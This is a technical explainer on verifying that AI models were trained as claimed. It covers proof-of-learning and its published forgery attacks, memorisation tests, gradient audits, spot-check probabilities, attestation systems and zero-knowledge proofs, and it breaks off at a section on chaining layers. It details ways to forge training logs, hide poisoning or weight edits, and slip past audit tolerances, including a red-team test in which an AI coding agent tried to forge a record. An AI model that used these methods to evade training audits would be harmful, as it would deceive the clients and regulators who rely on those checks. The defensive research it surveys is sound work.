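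δ has no universal value, because the noise depends on the model, data, hardware, learning rate and segment length. Jia and colleagues suggest the average size of a few updates as a rule of thumb, and expect the verifier to calibrate δ for each case.

The log's size is the size of one checkpoint multiplied by the number of checkpoints. A ResNet-50 checkpoint takes up about 92 MB in 32-bit numbers, so the log for the 78,000-step run would have the following sizes if the verifier reruns one segment per epoch.

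| Steps between checkpoints | Checkpoints | Size of log | Share of training that the verifier reruns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 390 (one epoch) | 200 | 18 GB | 100% |
| 100 | 780 | 72 GB | 26% |
| 12 | 6,500 | 600 GB | 3% |

Jia and colleagues point out that many trainers already save a checkpoint every epoch, so the first row requires no extra storage. But the verifier then has to repeat the entire run, and checking with less computation requires a larger log. Saving the weights as 16-bit numbers halves the sizes, while saving Adam's running averages along with the weights would triple them.

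### Why forging was supposed to cost more than training

Jia and colleagues define security so that a forged log counts as a break only if producing it takes less computation than the training did. They assume that the forger knows the final weights, the training data and the hyperparameters, but not the starting weights or the order of the batches.

A forger could work backwards from the final weights. In the one-weight model, a forger who holds 1.7 can easily solve for the previous weight, 2. In a large network, the gradient depends on the weights the forger is looking for, so the forger has to guess them, compute the gradient at the guess, see where the step lands, and guess again. Each guess takes at least one gradient computation, the same as an ordinary training step, so working backwards takes at least as much computation as training for the same number of steps. In tests on small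 networks, it took at least ten times as much. Taking fewer, larger steps to save work made the errors grow quickly. The starting weights this process produced also failed the statistical test.

The forger could instead train forwards from a new random start and steer towards the stolen model. The loss function would then have to contain the stolen weights, and this would be visible in the log.

Jia and colleagues only conjecture that working backwards always takes at least as much computation as training. Even if true, the conjecture covers only forged logs in which every step is genuine, and a forger just needs a log that passes verification. Jia and colleagues partly foresaw this problem, noting that a forger who knew Q could make Q genuine large updates in each epoch and hide false ones among the rest. They suggested a larger Q, extra random checks, or periodic tests of the model's accuracy.

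### Logs that pass without the training

The verifier applies its tolerance to each segment separately, and the allowances add up. Suppose the tolerance δ is 0.008, on a scale where unrelated models are 1 apart. Over 125 segments, the weights can then move a total distance of 1 without any training to account for it. Even a log with one checkpoint per epoch has 200 segments. A forger can therefore invent checkpoints that lead from a random start to the stolen model in tiny increments. If rerunning a segment also barely changes the weights, the claimed and recomputed results differ by less than δ, and the segment passes.

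Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning*, did this by changing the training images, too slightly for the eye to notice, until they produced almost no gradient. By their count, each forged step took 31 gradient computations and an honest step took one, so the forger saves work only because the forged log has fewer steps. A forged log of 1,000 steps takes 31,000 gradient computations, or 40% of the 78,000 in the honest run. Honest training took 4,607 seconds on CIFAR-10 and 17,756 seconds on CIFAR-100. The table shows how long a forged log could be and still pass while taking less time to produce than honest training. The second version of the attack altered many batches at once.

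| Task | Steps in the honest run | Forged steps, one batch at a time | Forged steps, many batches at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 78,000 | 1,000–4,000 | 1,000–6,000 |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-100 | 78,000 | 1,300–1,700 | 1,500–4,000 |
| ResNet-18, ten classes of ImageNet | 20,200 | 500–3,000 | 500–18,000 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that requiring a minimum number of steps would not stop the attack. Their ImageNet result supports this, but on the two CIFAR tasks, requiring 78,000 steps would have made the forgery take more computation than training.

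Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022) raise a different objection in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*. The verifier should choose the segment length and the tolerance, but Zhang and colleagues had set them to 100 steps and, for CIFAR-100, 0.1. When Fang and colleagues cut both to about a tenth, the attack no longer worked on CIFAR-100.

Their own forgery doesn't have this weakness, and it takes far less computation. It also keeps the recomputed movements tiny, but it does so through the hyperparameters that the forger writes into the log instead of by altering images. The forger essentially only has to calculate the invented checkpoints, which takes less computation than one forward pass per segment, however long the segment is. An honest training step takes about as much as three forward passes, because the backward pass takes about as much as two. For a 100-step segment,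 the forger therefore needs less than one forward pass of computation, while honest training needs about 300. The forged log has as many steps as the real one, and it passed even when the verifier reran every segment.

A second forgery by Fang and colleagues exploits the verifier's known rule of checking only the segments with the largest movements. The forger trains genuinely in as many segments as the verifier will check, makes the movements in those segments the largest, and invents the rest. With Q set to 5, the verifier selected the genuine segments every time. The forger must do about as much genuine training as the verifier reruns, so a check that takes less computation can also be forged with less.

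### Why a provable repair is hard

One fix is to make the tolerance depend on how far the weights moved. Suppose a log records that a segment moved the weights by 0.005, but rerunning it moves them by only 0.0001 in the same direction. The difference of 0.0049 is within a fixed tolerance of 0.008, but it is 49 times the recomputed movement. Fang and colleagues tested a rule that requires the difference to be smaller than both movements, which means their directions must be less than 60 degrees apart. The rule rejected the forgeries that exploited the fixed tolerance and accepted honest runs that used one-hundredth of the usual learning rate.

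The rule stops the known attacks, but that doesn't prove it will stop new ones. Fang and colleagues prove that there is a tightest possible threshold for any desired rate of accepting honest steps. To calculate it, the verifier would need to know how hardware noise is distributed at each step, which varies with the machine, the software and the current weights. Nobody has such a model of the noise. Even the tightest threshold may be too loose to reject forged steps, in which case no threshold would work.

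Similarly, for a check of only some segments to be as good as a full check, the verifier would have to choose segments whose correctness implies that all the others are correct too. The size of a movement can't establish this, because it doesn't measure how one segment depends on another. Choosing such segments would require a much better understanding of how neural networks learn.

Finally, it is unknown whether someone with the final weights could construct a completely genuine log with less computation than training takes. Training a large network can end at many different sets of weights and reach each of them by many routes. Fang and colleagues tried to reach a stolen model by reordering the training data, by generating artificial data, and by manipulating the optimiser, and none of these worked. In the reordering test, none of the training examples moved the forger's model closer to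 the stolen one. These results are encouraging, but Fang and colleagues stress that they don't prove such a forgery is impossible.

Bit-for-bit reproducible training would solve the noise problem, since the verifier could then set the tolerance to zero. Jia and colleagues considered saving space by storing hashes of the checkpoints in a Merkle tree, but decided against it because rounding noise would change the hashes. Reproducible arithmetic would remove that objection. If the verifier picks the segments at random after the trainer has committed to the log, the trainer also can't prepare for the check. Neither measure settles whether a fully genuine log can be produced with little computation.

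### Work spent and instructions followed

Research on proof-of-learning mixes two goals. One is to let a model's owner show, in a dispute with a thief, that the owner did the training. The other is to let a client or regulator confirm that the trainer followed the prescribed algorithm on the declared data.

Measuring security by cost suits the first goal, because a thief who has to spend as much as the owner did gains nothing from the theft. It is too weak for the second goal. Suppose a company trains a model on forbidden data for $1 million, then spends another $2 million constructing a clean log that ends in the same weights. Under Jia and colleagues' definition, this isn't a successful forgery because the forgery cost more than the training, even though the regulator has accepted a false claim.

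A dishonest trainer also differs from a thief because it knows everything about its own run, including the starting weights and the order of the batches, which a thief doesn't know. The failed attempts by Fang and colleagues to construct a genuine log are evidence about what thieves can do. They mention earlier work on an easier task, finding updates that lead between two known sets of weights from the same run, which is closer to a dishonest trainer's position. Choi and colleagues also cite research in which forged logs supported false claims about the training data of small networks.

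The second goal, however, comes with a fixed specification, which rules out much of what made the published forgeries possible. Zhang and colleagues altered the training images, which a trainer can't do if the client has already committed to the dataset. The forgery by Fang and colleagues that needs the least computation relies on hyperparameters chosen by the forger, which would differ from those specified. A dishonest trainer can still train almost as prescribed and use the tolerance to push the model slightly in a chosen direction at each step.

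### Testing what the model remembers

Choi and colleagues pursue the second goal and require protection against any feasible adversary, even one who uses more computing power than the original training did. They call this proof-of-training-data. The trainer hands over the data in order, the code and the checkpoints. A government would need as much computing power as all developers combined to rerun all their training, so Choi and colleagues look for a test that takes little enough computation to apply to every segment.

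Their test measures the model's brief overfitting to recent examples. They define memorisation of an example as the model's average loss on validation data, which it did not train on, minus its loss on that example. If the validation loss is 3.2 and the loss on an example falls from 3.2 to 2.9 between two checkpoints, memorisation of the example rises from 0 to 0.3. In an honest log, the average memorisation of a segment's data peaks at the checkpoint immediately after that segment, then gradually fades.

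This pattern appeared in GPT-2 and in Pythia, a family of open language models, where it was clearer with 1 billion parameters than with 70 million. It also appeared when GPT-2 went through the same data twice. It vanished when the checkpoints were compared with a different order of the data, so the test is sensitive to the claimed order as well as the content. Memorisation fades over the following checkpoints, so the test can also detect logs that combine parts of two runs.

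The same measurements give an upper limit on how much of a segment the trainer skipped. The verifier measures how much the memorisation of each validation example changed between two checkpoints, and finds the value that 10% of these changes fall below. About 10% of any claimed examples the trainer skipped should fall below that value too. So if only 2% of all the claimed examples do, the trainer can have skipped at most about 20% of them. The verifier needs only a small sample of the data for this. Choi and colleagues report that their checks take as little as 1.3% of the training computation, although the verifier may still need to rerun a suspicious segment.

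Memorisation doesn't rule out a second, genuine training log with different data that ends in the same weights. Choi and colleagues therefore require the trainer to commit in advance to a random seed that fixes the initial weights and the order of the data, so that the trainer can't choose either to steer the run. A statistical test of the initial weights isn't enough, because a forger can arrange properly distributed random numbers to lie close to a chosen model, as Zhang and colleagues did.

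Choi and colleagues report that their tests together catch all the practical attacks on proof-of-learning published up to then. But they describe the tests as heuristics and expect them to miss a false dataset that differs from the real one in only a few examples. The method is therefore better suited to finding a large undeclared change in the training data than to finding a small, deliberate manipulation. It also requires the verifier to see the data and the weights.

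### Comparing gradients instead of weights

OVIG, the scheme for auditing rented training, is designed to catch smaller departures. Su and colleagues still rerun segments and tolerate hardware noise, but they compare gradients instead of weights. The optimiser may clip or rescale an update before applying it to the weights, which can shrink a manipulation until comparing weights no longer reveals it.

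OVIG also examines the differences by percentile, because a single overall distance can hide a large change to a few weights. Suppose a model has a million weights and honest noise changes each entry of the gradient by 0.0001, giving a total Euclidean distance of 0.1. If the trainer also shifts 100 entries by 0.01 each, the distance only rises to about 0.14, which a cautious verifier might well tolerate. But those 100 entries are off by about 100 times as much as the rest, so they stand out in the top percentiles.

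To learn how much honest runs differ, someone first runs the prescribed training on several types of GPU and records the differences at each percentile. Su and colleagues did this on ten GPUs with language, image and diffusion models. The differences were generally largest early in training, so a short early run was enough to set the test's limits. When they reused the limits with other datasets, input lengths, GPUs or sets of trained layers, the test rejected honest work 0.055% of the time on average and 1.1% at worst.

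They then tested five kinds of cheating. The method caught every case in which the provider skipped part of a batch, used outdated updates, computed at lower precision or disturbed the data. In the fifth, the provider knew the limits and pushed the gradient as far as they allowed towards chosen wrong predictions, but the model never made those predictions. The same attack got past proof-of-learning in at least one setting, even with a checkpoint saved after every step, and defeated the memorisation test of Choi and colleagues in at least one setting.

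Saving checkpoints less often can keep the log small. When Su and colleagues increased the distance between checkpoints from 1 step to 2,000 on Qwen3, an open language model, storage and transmission fell by a factor of 1,996 and no attack succeeded. The audit added 14.3% to the computation needed for unverified training. This is low because the auditing committee reruns only a random part of the training. The figure also excludes the initial calibration runs, which the client would have to pay someone else to do.

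These results are much better than those of proof-of-learning, but they come from the designers' own tests, and Jia and colleagues also found no forgery that took little computation when they tested proof-of-learning. OVIG covers only deviations that show up in the gradients and exceed the limits. For smaller deviations, the evidence is that one strong attack failed, but a better one might succeed. OVIG doesn't cover manipulation of the optimiser's memory. Its guarantee also requires most of the committee, and whoever sets the limits, to be honest.

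A deposit that the provider forfeits if caught is supposed to make cheating unprofitable. This should work against a provider who wants to save computing time, because the saving can't exceed the cost of the training. The argument is weaker for a backdoor, which could be worth far more to an attacker than any deposit a provider would agree to pay.

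## How much does checking a random sample of steps guarantee?

If a verifier always reruns the largest updates, the trainer knows in advance which steps it has to compute honestly. Choosing the steps at random removes that advantage and lets the verifier calculate its chance of catching at least one false step. That chance is high when hundreds of steps are false, but low when only one or two are false and the sample is small.

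### The detection formula

Suppose the verifier checks each step with probability p, independently of the others, and a check always recognises a false step. One false step then escapes with probability 1 − p. If there are k false steps, all of them have to escape, which happens with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. The verifier therefore catches at least one with probability

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

| False steps | Chance of detection when checking 1% of steps | Share of steps to check for a 99% chance |
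|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 99% |
| 10 | 10% | 37% |
| 100 | 63% | 4.5% |
| 459 | 99% | 1% |

The formula doesn't depend on the length of the run. In a run of 100,000 steps, a provider who skips 459 saves less than half a percent of the computation, and a random check of 1% of the steps will almost certainly expose the skipping. Random checks therefore work well against a provider who wants to save money.

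Random checks work badly against a trainer who wants to deliver a different model. The trainer can compute 70,000 steps correctly, swap in the weights of a secretly trained model at the next step, and then continue correctly. All the later weights depend on the swap, but the number of false steps, k, is still 1 because each later step follows correctly from the state before it. In *ReplayAudit*, a scheme for auditing rented fine-tuning, Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) warn against counting such later steps as false when the verifier checks only single steps.

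A verifier who checks a fixed number of different steps is slightly more likely to detect cheating than the formula gives when more than one step is false. For 10 checks in a run of 200 steps, Xia and colleagues give detection probabilities of 5.00% for one false step, 22.83% for five and 40.85% for ten. The formula gives 5%, 22.6% and 40.1%.

Checking 1% of the steps can take more than 1% of the computation. If the trainer saves a checkpoint every ten steps, the verifier has to replay 5.5 steps on average to reach and check a randomly chosen one. The replay also exposes any false step along the way.

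The same arithmetic applies to false alarms. If rounding differences make a test wrongly reject 0.1% of honest steps, a verifier who checks 1,000 steps will reject an honest run 63% of the time. Su and colleagues therefore calculate the false-rejection rate for a whole audit as well as for a single interval.

Whether a small chance of detection deters cheating depends on the penalty. Suppose a trainer gains $1 million if it gets away with a false step, and the verifier checks a random 1% of steps. Cheating then pays on average unless the penalty exceeds $99 million. If the same gain required 100 false steps, a penalty of about $580,000 would deter it.

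### Why the trainer has to commit first

The formula holds only if the trainer commits to its record before the verifier draws the sample. A trainer that knew the sample in advance could compute only those steps honestly. In the protocol of Xia and colleagues, the trainer publishes a Merkle root of the whole record and the verifier acknowledges it. Hashing the record together with the next value from a public source of random numbers then determines the sample. Their prototype draws its random numbers locally instead.

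The parties could avoid outside randomness by deriving the sample from the record's hash alone. But the trainer could then keep changing harmless details in the record and recomputing the hash until the sample missed every false step. With 459 false steps and a 1% sample, this would take about 100 attempts on average, and each attempt might require little more computation than a hash.

Starting the audit before training has finished is also risky. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a provider can observe when checks happen and learn how often, or where, the client tends to look. It recommends waiting to audit until the provider has submitted all its commitments.

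### How Training Witnesses works

Liu and Sharma apply random checks to pretraining, where saving many checkpoints and sending them to a verifier would take a lot of storage and bandwidth. Their system, Training Witnesses, replays the checked steps on the trainer's own machine while the training state is still in memory. The verifier receives only a signed record and doesn't repeat any training.

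Before training, the system extracts the update function as a self-contained compiled program, measures its size and records its hash. It also records a hash of the initial state. An attestation program then does the following for every update:

1. It records fingerprints of the weights, the optimiser state and the batch.
2. The trainer performs the update, and the program records fingerprints of the new weights and optimiser state.
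3. The program computes a pseudorandom number from the records so far and secret material. In the tests, this selected 1% of updates for replay.
4. If it selects the update, the program restores the old state and runs the recorded update function again. It compares the weights' fingerprint, the complete optimiser state and one randomly chosen weight with what the trainer produced.
5. It signs each record with a key that it uses only once, so nobody can later rewrite an earlier part of the chain.

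The verifier checks the signatures, confirms that each update starts from the state where the previous one ended, and confirms that the program replayed the updates it selected. It also computes the fingerprint of the delivered weights and looks for it in the record. It can read the record as a stream, so the memory it needs doesn't grow with the length of the run.

The program hashes every passage of a fixed length in the training data. A verifier who suspects that the data included a benchmark question can hash the question and search for a match. The search can also show that a passage was absent, but it finds only exact matches, so it would miss a paraphrased question.

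### Why the projection exposes small edits

The optimiser's fingerprint uses secret random numbers that the program discards, so the verifier can't calculate it later. The verifier must be able to recompute the weights' fingerprint on its own hardware, so Liu and Sharma compute it by projecting the weights onto fixed random directions. For each direction, they multiply each weight by a fixed number and add up the results.

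Suppose a row of the model has three weights, 2, 1 and 3, and is projected onto only one direction, (0.48, 0.6, 0.64). The projection is 0.96 + 0.6 + 1.92 = 3.48. If the trainer changes the first weight to 3, the projection rises to 3.96, which reveals the change. To hide a change to the first weight, the trainer has to adjust another weight too. For example, raising the first weight by 5 and lowering the second by 4 leaves the projection at 3.48.

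With l random directions, any change to l or fewer weights in a row alters the row's projection and so changes the fingerprint. To hide a change, a trainer must therefore edit at least l + 1 weights in each row they alter. For a row of 4,096 weights and 41 directions, that is at least 42 weights.

Changes to many weights at once are harder to rule out. The 41 directions impose 41 conditions on 4,096 weights, which leaves 4,055 independent ways to change the row without altering its projection. The directions are public, so a trainer can search for a harmful change that leaves the projection the same.

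Liu and Sharma tried this on a 100-million-parameter model. They trained it to change its predictions on chosen sequences while preserving those on others, and penalised any change in the projection. They also removed the part of every update that would have changed the projection. The fingerprint still exposed every altered model they reported, and reducing the change in the projection made it harder to alter the chosen predictions without disturbing the others.

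I would not rely heavily on this result. In exact arithmetic, the restricted updates wouldn't change the projection, so the detection presumably came from rounding errors in the attack. An attacker who corrected those errors might avoid detection.

### Measured cost and detection

Liu and Sharma tested models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters. Training the 2.02-billion-parameter model on two H100 GPUs took at most 19% longer than normal and used at most 11% more memory. The overhead is low partly because the system copies the optimiser state while the GPUs are exchanging data, and waits for the copy to finish only if it has to replay that update. The measurements covered 100 million tokens, compared with 400 billion in Gensyn's run.

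The detection tests used training runs in which sequences had been inserted, removed or substituted without being declared. When the amount of changed data was enough for poisoning, according to earlier research, replaying 1% of updates detected the changes almost every time. The detection rates closely matched the theory. Choi and colleagues' memorisation test did worse overall and could not reliably detect added data.

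These tests spread the altered sequences evenly over the run, which makes them easier for random checks to catch. Checking a random 1% of updates has a 92% chance of catching a trainer that puts one undeclared sequence into each of 250 updates, but only a 5% chance if the trainer packs the same 250 sequences into five updates. Concentrating the sequences might influence the model less, but the detection tests don't show whether it does.

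*Probabilistic Audits for Verifiable Training and Outcome Improvement in Decentralized Learning* (Madrigal-Cianci and Chordia, 2026) describes the closest earlier method. According to Liu and Sharma, it also replays random steps, but relies on full checkpoints, which require a lot of resources from both the trainer and the verifier. For a 2.02-billion-parameter model trained with Adam in 32-bit numbers, the weights and optimiser memory take up about 24 GB at every step. Liu and Sharma found their own method much faster on a 100-million-parameter model, although they chose a simple version of the older method as the baseline.

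### The program on the trainer's machine

The trainer controls the computer that runs the attestation program. Liu and Sharma therefore hide the program's code and keys inside an obfuscated virtual machine, and assume that the trainer can't extract, alter or imitate it. If this assumption is wrong, the trainer could sign an invented record, and replaying a larger share of updates wouldn't help.

Their formal proof assumes something stronger than obfuscation, such as a zero-knowledge virtual machine, which produces a cryptographic proof that a program ran correctly. But they measured the 19% overhead with the obfuscated version, so the formal proof doesn't apply to the system they measured, and the overhead of the more secure version remains unknown.

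Liu and Sharma ran a limited test of the obfuscation. They gave the software to an AI coding agent, Kimi K3, and asked it to produce a valid record for a model trained on undeclared data. It had not succeeded after eight hours. They acknowledge that this wasn't a professional security audit. A developer with a large budget and months to work on the problem would be a much more serious attacker.

The verifier also has to trust the initial state. An agreed seed can establish that state for a model trained from scratch. For fine-tuning, Liu and Sharma assume that inspection would reveal anything substantial the trainer had hidden in the starting model, but a backdoor may be hard to find this way.

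A trainer could also abandon any run in which the program selects a false update for checking, and start again. To prevent this, the verifier registers each attempt and treats an abandoned one as a failure. Liu and Sharma say a trainer would need about 100 complete runs on average to get a false run accepted, but this is true only if each run contains about 459 false updates. With one false update, the average is 1.01 runs, so the registration rule is essential.

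### What the bound guarantees for a few false steps

Liu and Sharma prove that a record with k false updates passes with probability at most εᵏ, where ε is the greatest chance that any single false update goes undetected. When the program replays 1% of updates, ε is at least 0.99, so the theorem guarantees at most a 1% chance of detecting a single false update.

The guarantee is weaker still for a change to the weights that the projection misses. Even if the program replays that update, it compares only one individual weight, so it catches the change only if that weight was altered. In a model with 2.02 billion weights, such a change to 42 of them has about a one in five billion chance of detection. Because ε has to cover this case, the theorem guarantees only about a one in ten million chance of detection for 459 false updates, rather than 99%.

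Most cheating is easier to detect than this worst case. Training on undeclared data with Adam normally also changes the optimiser's memory, which the program compares in full during a replay, so the simple formula applies. A hidden change to half the weights has a 0.5% chance of detection. Comparing all the weights during a replay would close most of the remaining gap, since the program has already recomputed them. Even then, a single false update would have a 99% chance of going undetected.

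### Checking blocks when the client can't see the weights

A company that fine-tunes its own closed model for a client won't hand over checkpoints, so in AFTUNE, a system by Jin and colleagues, a trusted execution environment on the provider's side replays the selected parts of the run and reports only the result. The environment they used had 16 GB of memory, too little for a full training step of a large model, so AFTUNE divides the run into blocks, each covering a few layers over a few steps.

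During training, the provider saves and hashes what passes between neighbouring blocks: the intermediate results of the forward pass, the gradients of the backward pass, and the weights and optimiser states. The protected program loads one block, checks its inputs against the hashes, repeats the computation, and checks that the results match the provider's within small rounding differences. The output of one block has to match the input of the next, and the chain starts from the client's own data and the published hash of the base model.

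With blocks of four layers and eight steps, training took 21% longer for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 17% longer for a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. Storage is a bigger problem. The Llama run produced 146 GB of records over 128 steps on 2,048 examples, so 10,000 similar steps would produce about 11 TB.

The protected hardware is also slow. It took 48 seconds to check one of roughly 128 blocks, while the whole training run, with recording, took 76 seconds. Checking 20% of the blocks one after another would take about 20 minutes. The client can spread the work over several machines without occupying GPUs, but the audit would still use much more computing time than this short training run.

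Jin and colleagues calculate the chance of detection for several kinds of cheating, assuming the provider concentrates its changes in as few blocks as possible.

| What the provider does | Share of blocks checked | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| Skips half the steps | 5% | 99.3% |
| Skips a quarter of the steps | 5% | 87.3% |
| Poisons 10% of the examples | 20%, chosen from all blocks | 35.9% |
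| Poisons 10% of the examples | 10%, chosen from blocks that receive data | 97.8% |
| Changes 10% of the weights at one step | 50% | 50.0% |

Poisoned data has to enter through one of the 16 blocks that receive data, so the client can check most of them with a small budget. But the provider can change the weights in any block. In the last row, the provider alters a single block, and the chance of detection equals the share of blocks the client checks.

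A provider might also be able to exploit the allowance for rounding by adding up many small changes, each within the allowance, over a long run. Jin and colleagues found that a successful attack on the weights required changes far larger than the rounding differences, but they tested only a single change to the finished weights.

### Looking harder at suspicious steps

Random checks could catch more if the verifier concentrated them on steps that look unusual. Xia and colleagues rank steps by the change in the loss and the size of the update, then draw some checks from the highest-ranked steps and the rest from all the others. Unlike the selection rule in proof-of-learning, this gives every step some chance of being checked, as long as at least one check is drawn from the lower-ranked steps.

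They tested it with LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. In 200-step runs of a 7-billion-parameter model, the high-ranked group contained 9 of 15 steps with a false learning rate, but only 1 of 15 skipped updates. On a 1.5-billion-parameter model, they compared the time an audit needed to have at least a 90% chance of selecting a false step. Guided sampling reduced this time by 49% and 67% in two learning-rate tests, but increased it by 38% in a test with skipped updates.

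Xia and colleagues set the number of checks using their knowledge of which steps were false, which a real auditor wouldn't have. The provider also reports the losses and update sizes itself, so it can make a false step look ordinary. An auditor with access to the checkpoints could measure how much the weights changed between them. A provider that swapped in a different model would then have to make one conspicuously large change or spread the change over many smaller false steps, and random checks are more likely to catch at least one false step when there are many.

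## How is a gradient step turned into a cryptographic proof?

A cryptographic proof covers every training step, whereas random spot checks can easily miss a single false one. The verifier needs neither the data nor the weights to check it. To produce the proof, the trainer writes each step as a list of equations, commits to all the numbers in them, and proves that the committed numbers satisfy the equations. Additions and multiplications are easy to write this way, but rounding, comparisons, exponentials and square roots are harder, and most of the ingenuity in these systems goes into handling them.

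### The one-weight step as equations

For the step with w = 2, x = 3, y = 5 and a learning rate of 0.1, the equations are

e = wx − y

g = ex

10w′ = 10w − g

The error e is 1 and the gradient g is 3. Multiplying the last line by 10 removes the fraction and gives 17 = 20 − 3, so the trainer can store the new weight, 1.7, as the whole number 17. If the trainer tried to deliver 1.5 instead, the line would become 15 = 20 − 3, which is false.

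The trainer supplies e and g along with the inputs and the result. The equations only have to hold for these numbers, however the trainer found them. This helps with operations such as square roots, which are easier to check than to compute.

However, storing the weight exactly takes more digits with every step. Repeating the step on the same example gives 1.67, then 1.667, and after 1,000 steps the weight has 1,000 decimal places. The trainer therefore has to round the weight and prove that it rounded correctly.

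### Finite fields

The simplest finite field consists of the whole numbers from 0 to p − 1 for some prime p. After each operation, we keep only the remainder after dividing by p. With p = 101, the sum 60 + 50 = 110 becomes 9. The number 98 stands for −3, because 98 + 3 = 101, which becomes 0.

Additions and multiplications in a field are exact, so their order never affects the result. The proofs rely on another property of fields, that two different polynomials of degree d take the same value at no more than d points. In a very large field, the two polynomials will therefore almost certainly differ at a randomly chosen point.

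Division is exact too, which makes rounding difficult. In the field with 101 elements, 17 ÷ 10 is 32, far from the ordinary answer of 1.7, because 10 × 32 = 320, which leaves a remainder of 17 when divided by 101. Rounding depends on conditions such as whether a number is small, positive or the nearest one to another. No single field equation can express these conditions, because a field has no built-in notion of size.

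The numbers must also stay well below p, since a larger result would wrap around and could satisfy an equation it shouldn't. *zkDL* (Sun, Bai and colleagues, 2023), an early system for proving the training of deep networks, calls for a field with roughly 2²⁵⁶ elements at the common 128-bit security level, which leaves plenty of room for ordinary weights.

### Proving that a number was rounded correctly

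Fixed-point arithmetic stores every number as a whole number of some small unit. With a unit of one hundredth, 1.67 becomes 167 and 3.14 becomes 314. Their product is 52,438, but the unit is now one ten-thousandth. To return to hundredths, the trainer divides by 100 and writes

52,438 = 100 × 524 + 38

The result is 5.24, with a remainder of 38 to discard. The equation 52,438 = 100 × 524 + 38 isn't enough on its own, because 52,438 = 100 × 500 + 2,438 is also true and would let the trainer claim 5.00. The proof must therefore show that the remainder is between 0 and 99 and that the quotient is within the normal range. If the trainer claims a false remainder of 37, some field element still solves the equation, because any field element can be divided by 100, but that solution is at least about p/100 and fails the range check on the quotient.

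To prove that a number lies in a range, the trainer can split it into binary digits. Each digit b must satisfy b(b − 1) = 0, which is true in a field only for 0 and 1. If six such digits, weighted by 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, add up to the number, it lies between 0 and 63. zkDL therefore uses a power of two as its scale. Each output of a network layer is a sum of many products. Because zkDL rounds the sum once, it needs one range proof per output instead of one per multiplication.

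### Checking a matrix product without repeating it

Matrix products make up most of the computation in training, and a test by the mathematician Rūsiņš Freivalds checks them for much less than they cost to compute. Suppose the trainer claims that AB = C, where

A = [[1, 2], [3, 4]], B = [[5, 6], [7, 8]], C = [[19, 22], [43, 50]]

The verifier picks a random vector r, say (1, 2), and compares A(Br) with Cr. Br is (17, 23), and multiplying this by A gives (63, 143). Cr is also (63, 143), so the test passes. If the trainer changes the 22 to 23, the first entry of Cr becomes 19 + 2 × 23 = 65 and the test fails.

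Multiplying two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices in the ordinary way takes about 69 billion multiplications. The test needs three matrix-vector products, or about 50 million multiplications. If the verifier draws the entries of r from the whole field, a false C passes with probability at most 1/p.

As with random spot checks, the trainer must commit to its matrices before the verifier draws r at random. If the trainer knew r in advance, it could change both 19 and 22 to 21, and the first entry of Cr would still be 21 + 2 × 21 = 63.

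Freivalds' test requires the verifier to read all three matrices, which is a problem if the verifier isn't allowed to see the weights or has little computing power.

### Sumcheck

The sumcheck protocol of Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan replaces a claim about a long sum with a claim about one random point. Suppose the trainer says that 1×5 + 2×6 + 3×7 + 4×8 = 70. We can label the four positions with pairs of bits, 00, 01, 10 and 11, and find polynomials that take the right value at each position:

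a(x₁, x₂) = 1 + 2x₁ + x₂

b(x₁, x₂) = 5 + 2x₁ + x₂

At the four positions, a equals 1, 2, 3 and 4, and b equals 5, 6, 7 and 8. Every table of numbers has a polynomial like this in which no variable is squared, called its multilinear extension. The polynomial also has values at points outside the table. For example, at (2, 3), a is 8 and b is 12.

In round 1, the trainer keeps x₁ as a variable, sums a·b over both values of x₂, and sends the resulting polynomial. The verifier checks that the polynomial's values at 0 and 1 add up to 70, then picks a random number for x₁. Round 2 does the same for x₂.

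| Round | Polynomial from the trainer | Values at 0 and 1 | Random number | Value there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 + 28x + 8x² | 17 + 53 = 70 | 2 | 105 |
| 2 | 45 + 14x + x² | 45 + 60 = 105 | 3 | 96 |

Finally, the verifier calculates a(2, 3) × b(2, 3) = 8 × 12 = 96, which matches.

A trainer who claims 71 has to send a false first polynomial, because the true one's values at 0 and 1 add up to 70. It could send 17 + 29x + 8x². At x = 2 this gives 107, while the true value is 105, so the trainer now has to defend a second false claim. Each false claim leads to another in the next round, until the last check, which uses values the trainer can't choose. The trainer escapes detection only if the false polynomial equals the true one at a randomly chosen point, and two different quadratics agree at no more than two points.

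With v rounds and polynomials of degree d, the chance that a false claim goes undetected is at most vd/|S|, where |S| is the number of values the verifier draws from. *Sum-check protocol for approximate computations* (Bitan, DeStefano and colleagues, 2025) restates this classical bound. For the four-term sum in the field with 101 elements, the bound is 4/101, or about 4%. In a field with 2²⁵⁶ elements, it is negligible even for sums with billions of terms, since doubling the number of terms adds only one round.

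To check a whole matrix product, the verifier picks a random row coordinate u and a random column coordinate v. The extension of C at (u, v) mixes all the entries of C with random weights, much as Freivalds' vector does. This value must equal the sum, over every position w along the shared dimension, of A at (u, w) times B at (w, v). For matrices with 4,096 rows and columns, checking this sum takes 12 rounds with three coefficients each, so the trainer sends 36 numbers.

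The trainer's additional work is also modest in principle. *Scalable zkSNARKs for Matrix Computations* (Cong, Chow and colleagues, 2025) gives a way to prove each operation on n × n matrices with work proportional to n², while ordinary matrix multiplication takes work proportional to n³. But an operation on 256-bit field elements is far slower than one on the 8-bit or 16-bit numbers for which GPUs have dedicated circuits, and committing to the matrix entries takes additional time.

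### From a conversation to a file

The last step of a sumcheck needs the values of A and B at one random point. The trainer supplies these values using a polynomial commitment, which lets it prove what a committed polynomial equals at a chosen point without revealing the rest. The messages in the earlier rounds also leak some information about the matrices, so zero-knowledge versions of the protocol mask those messages.

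The Fiat–Shamir transform removes the need for a live verifier by taking each random number from a hash of all the messages so far. A dishonest trainer can then keep changing its messages and rehashing until it gets a convenient number. This attack is a real danger for spot checks, but it takes around 2¹²⁸ attempts with a field of 2²⁵⁶ elements and a 256-bit hash.

### Chaining layers

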